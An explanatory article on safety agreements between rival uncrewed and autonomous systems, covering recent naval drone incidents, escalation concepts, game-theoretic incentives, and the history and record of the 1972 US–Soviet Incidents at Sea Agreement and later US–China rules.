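# Mutual safety constraints between rival autonomous systems in contested environments

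## Rival machines, accidental escalation and the kinds of agreement that might prevent it

Mutual safety constraints are limits that rivals accept on how they operate near each other, so that a collision or malfunction does not grow into a conflict neither side wanted. Governments have used such measures for centuries, but the modern form dates from the Cold War. In 1972, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to harass each other's warships. Interest has revived because armed forces and companies now operate uncrewed vehicles that encounter rivals' ships, aircraft and machines at sea, in the air and in orbit. Competing firms' trading programs interact similarly in financial markets. In all these settings, an accident would hurt both sides, but each also has something to gain by putting pressure on the other.

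On 12 September 2026, the Ukrainian Navy announced that one of its uncrewed boats had destroyed a Russian one in the Black Sea (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine’s Sargan destroys Russian drone boat in first-ever naval drone battle*, 2026). Ukrainian military intelligence had found the target, and a Sargan-3000 boat armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun went to intercept it. Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, identified the Russian craft as an improved Zafir, a small, fast boat built for explosive attacks, and thought the fight most likely took place between Odesa and Crimea. The range was short and the water fairly calm. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* described footage of the Ukrainian operator firing short bursts into the hull, mast and antennas until the boat sank stern-first.

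Ukraine and Russia were at war, and the sinking was deliberate. Two uncrewed boats had already collided by accident in peacetime, during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. One boat stalled, and while officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water (The Japan Times, 2025). The makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, are commercial rivals. It was apparently the first high-profile accidental collision of its kind, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Both boats were taking part in the same navy's test, so neither government nor navy had to question a rival's motives. If one had been American and the other Chinese, each government would have had to judge quickly, on poor evidence, whether the collision was a glitch or an attack.

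### Terms

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. It is remotely piloted if a person steers it over a communication link; otherwise its own software steers it. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. It need not be a vehicle, so a trading program can qualify. Many craft are autonomous in some functions and controlled by a person in others. A person fired the uncrewed Sargan-3000's gun, although The New Voice of Ukraine called the turret "automated". An outside observer may have no way to tell whether a person is in control. Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so a weapon that picks its own targets can look just like a remotely piloted one, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

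A contested environment is a space that rivals use at the same time and where at least one disputes the other's presence or interferes with it. The Taiwan Strait is an example. In May 2026 the American company Seasats announced that its small uncrewed boat, the Lightfish, had travelled the length of the strait autonomously in five days and met several Chinese warships on the way (Taipei Times, 2026). Each meeting was an encounter, which is an occasion when rival systems come close enough to affect each other. An incident is an encounter that causes damage or a serious danger of it.

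Escalation is accidental when a conflict grows because of an event nobody intended, such as a collision or a malfunction. It is inadvertent when one side's deliberate act provokes a response that side did not foresee, as when a commander sends an uncrewed boat in for a closer look and the other side opens fire. It is deliberate when one side chooses to intensify the conflict. Writers often do not distinguish between the first two; CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) uses "inadvertent war" for both accidents and misunderstandings. But the remedies differ. Better software might have prevented the collision off California, but it would not stop a commander from misjudging how a rival will react.

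### What machines change

Human crews also collide and misread each other, but the 2021 CNAS study gives several reasons to expect machines to change the problem. One is speed. If one side's software reacts faster than any person can, the other side has a reason to remove people from its own decisions, even if it would rather keep them. Chinese scholars have used the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans "hyperwar", for combat too fast for people to control. A minor mistake, such as a shot at the wrong target, could then set off a series of replies before any officer had time to step in. The same speed would make a war harder to end. CNAS was describing a possible future, and the Black Sea duel was far from it because a person was doing the shooting.

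Software can also be brittle, performing well in the conditions its designers had in mind and failing abruptly outside them. Militaries have little data on rare events such as a surprise attack, so they cannot train or test software for them thoroughly. In 2021 CNAS judged that even the most advanced AI could not act on an instruction as broad as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," which a human officer would understand at once. Current language models cope with broad instructions far better, so that part of the argument has weakened. But a commander must still settle in advance how an autonomous system will behave in situations nobody has thought of, whereas a human captain can disregard an order that has stopped making sense.

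A rival may also misread what a machine is doing. On 16 June 2026, about 105 km northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon, a Lightfish sea drone came close enough to a Chinese guided-missile destroyer to film it. The boat costs about $240,000 and belonged to a private company, Seasats, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). Seasats also holds US government contracts worth more than $100 million, so a Chinese officer could reasonably have wondered whom the boat was working for. He might also have assumed that it carried explosives and chosen to treat it as an attack, a scenario described in the Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised*. That assumption would not be foolish after four years of explosive boats in the Black Sea.

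The owner cannot always clear things up either. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an earlier encounter a Chinese destroyer shadowed a Lightfish very closely for 20 minutes. The boat was broadcasting its position on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to avoid collisions. But Seasats learned of the encounter only afterwards, so even if the destroyer's captain had found someone to ask, that person would not have known about it.

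The same doubt about intent can arise over human forces, since a government does not fully control its captains. An autonomous system adds the possibility that no human intended what it did. How much this matters depends on when it happens. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a period of high tension. Even if the cause is a trivial navigation error, the neighbour may read it as something more serious.

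Militaries want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can keep operating when its radio link fails, but nobody can recall the vehicle while the link is down. Machines could therefore keep fighting after leaders agree to a ceasefire. CNAS cites the Battle of New Orleans as a precedent. British and American troops fought it because news that their governments had made peace had not yet reached them.

The last reason is that two systems can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. To demonstrate the risk, the researchers trained one language model on US driving practice, in which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian practice, in which they pull over to the left. The two specialised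 models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for base models without this training. The experiment was small, the models were versions of the now-obsolete GPT-3.5, and the researchers built the clash in, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur in real systems. Rival navies would find it harder than these researchers to detect such a clash early, because neither will hand over its software for a joint trial.

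Errors can also compound when each system's output becomes the other's input. This happened in the flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms added to a fall of about $1 trillion in US share values within 15 minutes.

Uncrewed systems may also make escalation less likely, because nobody dies when two empty boats collide. A government that has lost only equipment can more easily let the matter drop, and Sutton remarked that the loss of one expendable boat in the Black Sea was not significant in itself. But leaders who see fewer lives at stake may take bigger risks, as CNAS warned in 2021, and a collision still endangers people if either vessel is crewed. Encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft are at least as likely as those between two uncrewed craft, according to the 2024 CNAS study, and may carry higher stakes.

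### Arms control and confidence-building measures

Arms control means agreements to give up certain weapons, or certain features or uses of them, at some stage between research and battle. Confidence-building measures, such as notification or rules of conduct, leave the weapons in place but make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. They are usually voluntary.

In 2024, CNAS thought the second route more promising for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Weapons close to full autonomy are already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target and can home in on electronic emissions. In a war, each side would try to cut the other's communications, so both would need machines able to act alone. CNAS expected any promise not to use such machines to collapse under that pressure. A ban would also have to distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones,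 which differ mainly in their code.

Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a longer study that kept the title of her 2022 paper, records that a number of states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty. Britain argued that a treaty alone could not reduce risk, and that states would need confidence-building measures even if they signed one.

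Such measures traditionally fall into four types:

- Exchange of information. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 belongs here, and so does advance notice of exercises. A more local version is the deconfliction line, a direct channel through which opposing forces tell each other where they will operate.
- Observation or inspection. States invite foreign officers to watch an exercise or allow them onto a base. The Vienna Document, which European and North American states agreed in 1990, provided for on-site inspections.
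- Conduct rules, which set out how to behave in an encounter, for example by keeping clear or not simulating an attack.
- Restraints on operations. A 1999 version of the Vienna Document limited how often states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops.

Puscas found that restraints are the rarest of these measures in agreements among many states, and that they are more common between two rivals or within a region. That makes sense, because a restraint, unlike a notification, requires a military to give something up.

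Because these measures are voluntary, they are hard to verify, but they also bring in governments that would refuse a treaty. CNAS wrote in 2024 that they help states that want to avoid a clash but do not stop a state that has decided to escalate. They can also make a crisis worse, because if one side breaks a rule, the other may retaliate for an act it might otherwise have ignored.

### Two kinds of incentive

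Whether an agreement can hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Suppose two boats, A and B, approach each other head-on. Each can turn to starboard (its right) or to port (its left). If they make the same choice, they pass safely. If they choose differently, they turn into each other's path and collide. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better.

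| | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| A turns to starboard | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A turns to port | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. Both sides want to avoid the collision, and they can do so if both turn to starboard or both turn to port. The international collision regulations specify starboard. Once A expects B to turn to starboard, A can only lose by turning to port, so the rule needs no inspectors. Hammond and colleagues call failure in such cases miscoordination, and observe that communication can prevent it, because one party can announce its move and has no reason to lie. A convention fixed beforehand is most useful when there is no time to talk or no shared channel.

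Suppose both sides have agreed to keep their uncrewed boats a certain distance from each other's warships. A side that sends its boats closer gathers better intelligence and shows resolve, to the other side's disadvantage.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating in either case, and so does B, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Talking does not help much, because each side would promise restraint whatever it meant to do.

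Repeated encounters can help sustain a limit. Suppose each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later round. The side that breaks it first gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If *w* is the chance that each round is followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*). Neither side gains by breaking the limit when that number is at least 1, so *w* must be at least one half. Navies that patrol the same strait for decades easily meet that condition. But this reasoning holds only if the victim notices the breach, so verification (checking that the other side is keeping the agreement) must make detection likely enough to deter cheating.

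The same payoffs apply to software testing, though skimped testing is harder to see than a boat that comes too close. Two militaries might both prefer that each test its software thoroughly, yet each may cut testing short for fear that the other will field a system first. CNAS called this pattern a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Real encounters usually contain both problems at once. Seasats said the Chinese warships that the Lightfish met in the Taiwan Strait were not transmitting their identity on AIS. Warships are generally free to turn AIS off, which hides them from a rival but also removes information that both vessels could use to stay apart. Hammond and colleagues add that the two problems are worth keeping separate because more capable AI should make miscoordination rarer but may make the outcome worse where interests clash.

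### Counting the risk

A simple piece of accounting shows where an agreement can act:

expected escalations per year = encounters per year × chance of an incident per encounter × chance that an incident escalates

In a purely illustrative case, rival systems have 1,000 encounters a year, each encounter has a 2% chance of becoming an incident, and each incident has a 1% chance of escalating. That gives 20 incidents and 0.2 escalations a year, or one escalation every five years on average. Because the factors multiply, halving each of them cuts the expected number of escalations to an eighth (500 × 1% × 0.5% = 0.025 a year), or one every 40 years.

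Restraints on operations reduce the number of encounters, for example by keeping both sides' armed boats out of a strait. Conduct rules reduce the chance that an encounter leads to an incident. Advance notice can reduce both, because it lets other vessels stay away or arrive prepared. A hotline or deconfliction line reduces the chance that an incident escalates, because one side can explain a collision before the other retaliates. A circuit breaker, a preset limit that automatically halts activity when it is crossed, can also reduce the chance of escalation, and it works without waiting for anyone to make a call. Inspection affects these factors only indirectly, by showing each side that the other is keeping to the restraints and rules. This matters a great deal in a prisoner's dilemma but hardly at all in a coordination problem.

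The number of encounters is probably rising. In October 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported on a first deployment for one of the navy's uncrewed vessels. If encounters grew tenfold and nothing else changed, the example above would yield two escalations a year. Incidents can also happen without rivalry. After a pleasure boat and an uncrewed research vessel collided on Lake Erie, US accident investigators found that the research vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026).

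The third factor, the chance that an incident escalates, is the hardest to estimate. The 2024 CNAS study concedes that few major wars have begun by accident, so there is little history to draw on. The chance also changes with political conditions. CNAS argues that missile-armed navies gain so much by striking first that a misunderstanding between the United States and China could spiral faster than in earlier confrontations. Using an average hides this variation. For example, 950 of the 1,000 encounters might happen in calm times, when one incident in a thousand escalates, and 50 during a crisis, when one in five does. With the same 2% chance of an incident, the calm encounters would contribute 0.019 expected escalations a year and the crisis encounters 0.2. An agreement that both sides honour in quiet years but drop in a crisis would therefore fail to reduce more than nine-tenths of the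 risk.

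## The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement

On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, usually known as INCSEA. It sets rules of conduct for warships and military aircraft on and over the high seas, and provides for a private complaints channel and a yearly meeting between the two navies. It does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The agreement has outlasted several crises and the Soviet Union, so it offers unusually good evidence on whether rivals keep such rules when relations are bad.

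### Collisions in the 1960s

From 1945 to about 1960, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mainly in the air, as American planes gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes inside it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in these incidents.

In the 1960s the Soviet navy, until then largely a coastal force, began to follow American ships around the world. Its crews aimed weapons and searchlights at carrier groups, fired flares, and manoeuvred dangerously while the carriers were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Americans joined in, as the historian David Winkler recounts in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called these encounters "an extremely dangerous,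 but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had taken part in one himself, with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962.

The best-known collisions happened in the Sea of Japan in 1967. The American destroyer Walker, which was helping to screen the aircraft carrier Hornet, collided with one Soviet destroyer on 10 May and another on 11 May, and each government blamed the other. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) compares the American account with that of Anatoly Sobolev, who commanded the first Soviet ship. Sobolev had orders to monitor the carrier, and the intelligence officers aboard his ship also wanted photographs of a new American escort, which meant coming within 200 to 300 metres of it. The American destroyers' job was to keep him out. The year before, the Walker had been ordered to "shoulder" a Soviet destroyer, which means to steer into contact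 with it to make it turn away. Each captain was doing what his navy wanted, and their conflicting orders made a collision likely.

The damage was minor: a torn-off boat and a broken antenna on the first day, and two holes in the second Soviet ship. But Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed that the government consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. On 16 April 1968, the Johnson administration instead offered Moscow talks. The following month, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the carrier Essex, killing the bomber's entire crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow still did not take up the offer for another two and a half years.

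### How the two navies reached a text

On 10 November 1970, a Soviet official told the American embassy in Moscow that his government was ready to talk. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal, killing Soviet sailors. An American diplomat wondered whether the two events were connected. Winkler doubts it, because a bureaucracy would not react that quickly.

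He gives more weight to slower changes. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from about two million tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and the Soviet navy could not protect it everywhere. An agreement would also make the US Navy treat the Soviet navy as an equal, which would raise the Soviet navy's standing abroad and among the Soviet armed services. Soviet admirals were also worried about their own captains. During the first round of talks, a Soviet officer told an American delegate that the navy had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties because the older officers had trained on coastal craft. He said some of these young captains might lack the necessary maturity and ship-handling skill.

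To prepare for the talks, President Nixon ordered a study with particular attention to military and intelligence factors (National Security Council, *US-Soviet Incidents at Sea*, 1971). Delegations from the two navies met in Moscow in October 1971 and agreed on most issues. They disagreed mainly over whether to fix minimum distances between ships. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) told his White House colleagues that the Soviets had also made their final approval depend on a second round, in which they expected some American concessions on encounters between aircraft. Nixon then ordered another study (National Security Council, *US-Soviet Talks on Preventing Incidents at Sea*, 1971).

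In the same week as the first round, the two governments announced that Nixon would visit Moscow the following May, which gave both delegations a deadline. According to Winkler's December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, took the announcement to mean that they had a deal, because leaders like to sign agreements at summits. The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before the summit. According to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances on the promise that the two sides could discuss distances again later. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, signed for the United States. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who in 1967 had publicly accused the Walker of ramming his ships on purpose, signed for the Soviet Union.

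### What the agreement requires

Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists both summarise the text. Its main provisions are:

- Keeping clear. Ships near each other stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision.
- Formations and flight operations. A ship near the other side's formation does not manoeuvre in a way that hinders it. It keeps well clear of ships that are launching or recovering aircraft, or taking on supplies under way. Formations do not carry out manoeuvres in internationally recognised traffic lanes.
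- Surveillance. A ship may watch another, but from a distance that avoids the risk of collision and without "embarrassing or endangering" it.
- Signals. Ships in sight of each other use agreed signals to show what they intend to do. Surface ships exercising with submerged submarines signal that the submarines are there.
- Simulated attacks. Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges. Pilots approach with caution, and do not practise attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
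- Advance notice. Each side normally gives three to five days' warning of any action at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Complaints. The navies exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in their embassies.
- Annual review. Delegations meet every year to discuss how the agreement is working.

At the first annual review, in Washington in May 1973, the two sides added a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

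The agreement builds on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which apply to all vessels on the high seas. These regulations determine which of two vessels must give way and what lights and signals each must show. When two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. INCSEA obliges captains to observe the letter and spirit of the COLREGs and adds rules for situations they do not fully cover, such as surveillance and encounters between aircraft and ships. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, states that no internationally recognised rules existed for encounters between aircraft and ships.

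The signals mainly solve a coordination problem. In 1974 the two navies adopted their own table of coded messages, which a ship can send by flag, flashing light or radio. The ban on simulated attacks addresses something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because aiming a missile launcher at a rival ship shows resolve and tests its reaction. Breaches of the ban are easy to detect without inspecting bases, since the victim is always present and usually has a camera. The 2008 instruction describes video as "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation" and advises crews to include part of their own ship for perspective. Crews have 15 working days to submit a detailed report, which the American delegation can use at the annual review.

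### What it leaves out

The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to state how close ships could come to each other. According to Winkler, the Americans refused because fixed distances would have hindered their intelligence gathering and because they feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. US naval intelligence thought fixed distances would hurt the Soviets less, because American warships opened to visitors on hundreds of foreign port calls while Soviet ships were much less accessible. Soviet delegates raised the proposal again at later reviews. Some American participants told Winkler that it was probably harmless and addressed a real concern.

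A fixed minimum distance would have made violations easier to prove. Two captains can argue about whether a ship stayed "well clear", but a radar plot would show whether it came within, say, 500 metres. But a fixed limit also encourages captains to go right up to it, and a distance that is safe for a slow ship in calm weather may be dangerous for a fast one in a storm. Moss argued in 2018 that the balance had shifted in favour of a fixed limit. Modern sensors let ships and aircraft watch each other from farther away, and radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure. American captains also have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and a fixed limit would help them judge when a low pass had become a threat.

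The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface. The United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. This is probably because a submerged submarine depends on staying hidden. It cannot signal its intentions or keep an agreed distance from a rival without revealing its presence. In November 1974, two and a half years after the signing, an American and a Soviet nuclear submarine collided near Scotland and narrowly avoided sinking each other, the EurAsian Times reported. A CIA memo declassified in 2017 made the collision public.

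The agreement also stops at the edge of territorial waters, and its definition of aircraft covers only manned ones.

### The record

The most quoted evidence that the agreement worked is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo's only source for these numbers is a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, published 35 years after the decline. Pedrozo does not explain who counted the incidents, or whether an "incident" meant a collision, a breach of the rules or a complaint. He also dates the Walker collisions to May 1968, a year too late, so his details about the period need checking.

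The agreement's apparent effect also depends on the starting year. Redden and Saunders found that incidents dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement existed, and rose again in 1970, so a comparison with 1970 would make the agreement look more effective than a comparison with 1969. Navies also do not record every incident. In its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), the U.S. Navy told its commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, and that an encounter they had judged safe and professional might still count as a violation. Records from the early 1970s are unlikely to be more complete.

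Other evidence also suggests a decline. John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early ...". Winkler also concludes that incidents dropped substantially during the agreement's first decade. A large fall is therefore likely, but the 60% figure is too poorly documented to use in calculating risk.

The first crisis under the agreement came 17 months after it was signed, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Pedrozo reports that no serious incident occurred and gives the agreement part of the credit. Both governments had other strong reasons to be careful, so the episode does not show that the rules prevented an incident. But the two navies did not abandon the rules when a collision would have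 been most dangerous.

Compliance was not perfect. In April 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, the Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and American officials considered postponing the annual review, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. A Pentagon legal adviser dissuaded them, arguing that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the right place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings that had accompanied earlier meetings. This offended their hosts, who pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

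A harder test came in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese ships that were trying to recover the wreckage. According to Winkler, in *Trust Began with a Lie*, the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The harassment stopped. At the next review, in 1984, the Soviet delegates discussed their conduct openly and tried hard to restore confidence. This is the best evidence for the agreement, because Soviet behaviour changed after a specific complaint, when relations were very poor. However, the evidence rests on the memories of American admirals, who had an interest in believing that their protest had worked.

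In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were testing Soviet territorial claims by exercising innocent passage (the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial sea peacefully) in waters that Moscow regarded as its own. INCSEA did not apply there, and clearer rules of seamanship would not have helped, because the ramming was deliberate and the dispute was about whether the American ships had a right to be there. The two governments resolved it by agreeing on how to interpret the law of innocent passage.

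All this evidence concerns incidents. It is harder to say whether the agreement made war less likely, because none of the earlier incidents had led to war either. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 incidents a year in the five years before the agreement. If each had a 0.6% chance of escalating, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 500 escalated (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). So the peaceful record before 1972 does not rule out a risk as high as 0.6 escalations a year, or one close to zero. If the risk was close to zero, the agreement saved ships and lives but had little effect on the chance of war.

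### Why incidents fell

Détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s, could alone explain the fall in incidents. It certainly helps to explain why the agreement was signed, since the summit provided the occasion and the deadline. It explains the later record less well. Relations deteriorated badly after the invasion of Afghanistan, yet the two navies' behaviour remained "correct and professional", with small exceptions, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. The reviews also continued, with only one notable delay, in 1985, when the Americans postponed the May meeting until November after the killing of a US Army major in East Germany.

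Growing Soviet interest in free navigation is a more serious rival explanation. By 1970 Soviet ships and aircraft were gathering intelligence off both American coasts, and Soviet merchant ships were sailing worldwide, so the Soviet Union had as much to lose from harassment at sea as the United States did. Redden and Saunders treat this shared interest as one of three motives for the agreement, along with détente and the fear of escalation, which they consider the most important. But the interest did not produce restraint by itself. In 1970 the Soviet fleet was larger than ever and held an exercise with more than 200 vessels, and incidents increased that year.

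The collision regulations are the weakest alternative explanation for the reported fall. Governments adopted the current version in October 1972, but it took effect only in July 1977, after the fall. An older version already existed in 1967, when Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, accused American ships of breaking it. Ships therefore collided before INCSEA even though their captains already had rules.

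Winkler and Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist who studied the agreement in the 1980s, attribute much of its success to its design, which included having naval officers run it themselves. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review, told his colleagues not to brag or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. The Soviet navy had its own reason to protect the arrangement, since no other Soviet service had a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Winkler argues in his dissertation that this channel changed the two navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had. The Walker case supports his argument, since the formal protests after the first collision did not prevent another the next day.

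The two navies also kept their exchanges private. The US Navy had a stamp for documents that only American and Soviet officials were to see. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The admiral probably could not have done that in front of the press. The 2008 instruction keeps these exchanges separate from formal diplomacy by prohibiting officers from describing messages to the Russian naval attaché as diplomatic protests.

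The rules that banned particular acts were also specific enough to argue about. For example, a navy could use a photograph to check a complaint that one of its ships had aimed its guns at the other side's ships, and could tell its captains not to do so. The obligations applied to both navies. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained of a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

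Winkler has been close to his subject, having worked on INCSEA matters as a naval reservist, and most of the testimony he draws on is American. The agreement also depended on its setting. The most likely account combines the explanations. By 1970 both navies wanted fewer collisions, but neither could be sure that the other would hold back, and their captains had no shared understanding of what holding back meant. The agreement gave them one, along with a way to complain when someone broke the rules, but it could not have made the navies want fewer collisions in the first place. Redden and Saunders make the same point about the later US–China arrangements modelled on it, under which incidents have continued because China objects to the American operations themselves. According to a review from Air University, Winkler's 2017 book shows that navies can cooperate because of political tension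 as well as in spite of it.

Britain signed an agreement with Moscow similar to the 1972 one in 1986, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists ten more NATO members that did so, the last of them Turkey in 2004.

### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

INCSEA did not cover land or territorial waters. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum to cover them, and a joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 to draft a text. The two countries' most senior officers signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990.

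The 1989 US–Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covers four peacetime situations. Two are accidental or emergency entry into the other side's territory and the dangerous use of lasers, which can injure a pilot's eyes or damage equipment. The agreement also forbids each side to hamper the other's operations dangerously in a "Special Caution Area", or to interfere dangerously with the other's command and control networks, which commanders use to direct their forces. A commander who cannot reach his units may suspect that an attack has begun, and the units may act on old orders. By 2008 the US Navy listed injurious lasers and deliberate interference with communications among the acts that INCSEA itself prohibited.

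### Where the agreements stand now

Russia took over the Soviet Union's rights and obligations under both agreements, and the US Navy's 2008 instruction requires American forces to comply strictly with each. INCSEA reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, although an American law passed in response to Russia's actions in Ukraine forbade cooperation between the two militaries. Delegations met in Naples in 2016, in Newport, Rhode Island, in 2017, and, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), in Moscow on 25 July 2018. The meetings have been less regular than during the Cold War, and Moss mentions breaks of several years.

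Conduct has also become rougher. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. Two months later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea*, a Russian frigate interfered with an American carrier group during flight operations in the Mediterranean. Winkler described the aerial encounters that spring as "rare hiccups" in a long record. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, took the matter more seriously, saying that the Americans had used the Naples review to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful" (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*, 2016). On the Russian side, the chairman of the parliament's defence committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, criticised the agreement in 2016 for still not specifying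 how close ships and aircraft may come.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not end INCSEA. In March 2022 the US Navy was still telling commanders to report violations so it could raise them at the annual consultations, and Winkler wrote in December 2023 that the agreement "remains in place with Russia today". The evidence that the 1989 agreement remains in force is older. The 2008 instruction treats it as binding on both countries, and in 2018 Moss still counted it among the successes of military diplomacy.

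## Rules for encounters between US and Chinese ships and aircraft

The United States and China have no equivalent of INCSEA. Between 1998 and 2015 they adopted three weaker instruments that cover many of the same issues: a forum for talks, a code shared with other Pacific navies, and a memorandum on conduct. Dangerous encounters have continued, partly because of gaps in the texts but mainly, it seems, because China has sometimes wanted encounters to be dangerous.

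### The three instruments

The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for meetings but contains no detailed rules of conduct. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans hoped to use the meetings to settle procedures for ships and aircraft that come close to each other, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

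In April 2014, the 21 navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regional forum, approved the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It gives captains a common set of signals and radio phrases and lists acts to avoid, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at another ship.

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft about 135 miles east of Hainan, as Kraska and Pedrozo recount in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016). According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, the incident led to eight weeks of negotiations, including five week-long meetings. That November the two countries' defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour and another on giving notice of major military activities. The preamble of the first, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding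 the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), refers to the COLREGs, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the 1998 agreement and CUES. Its rules apply to naval vessels and military aircraft and are not legally binding.

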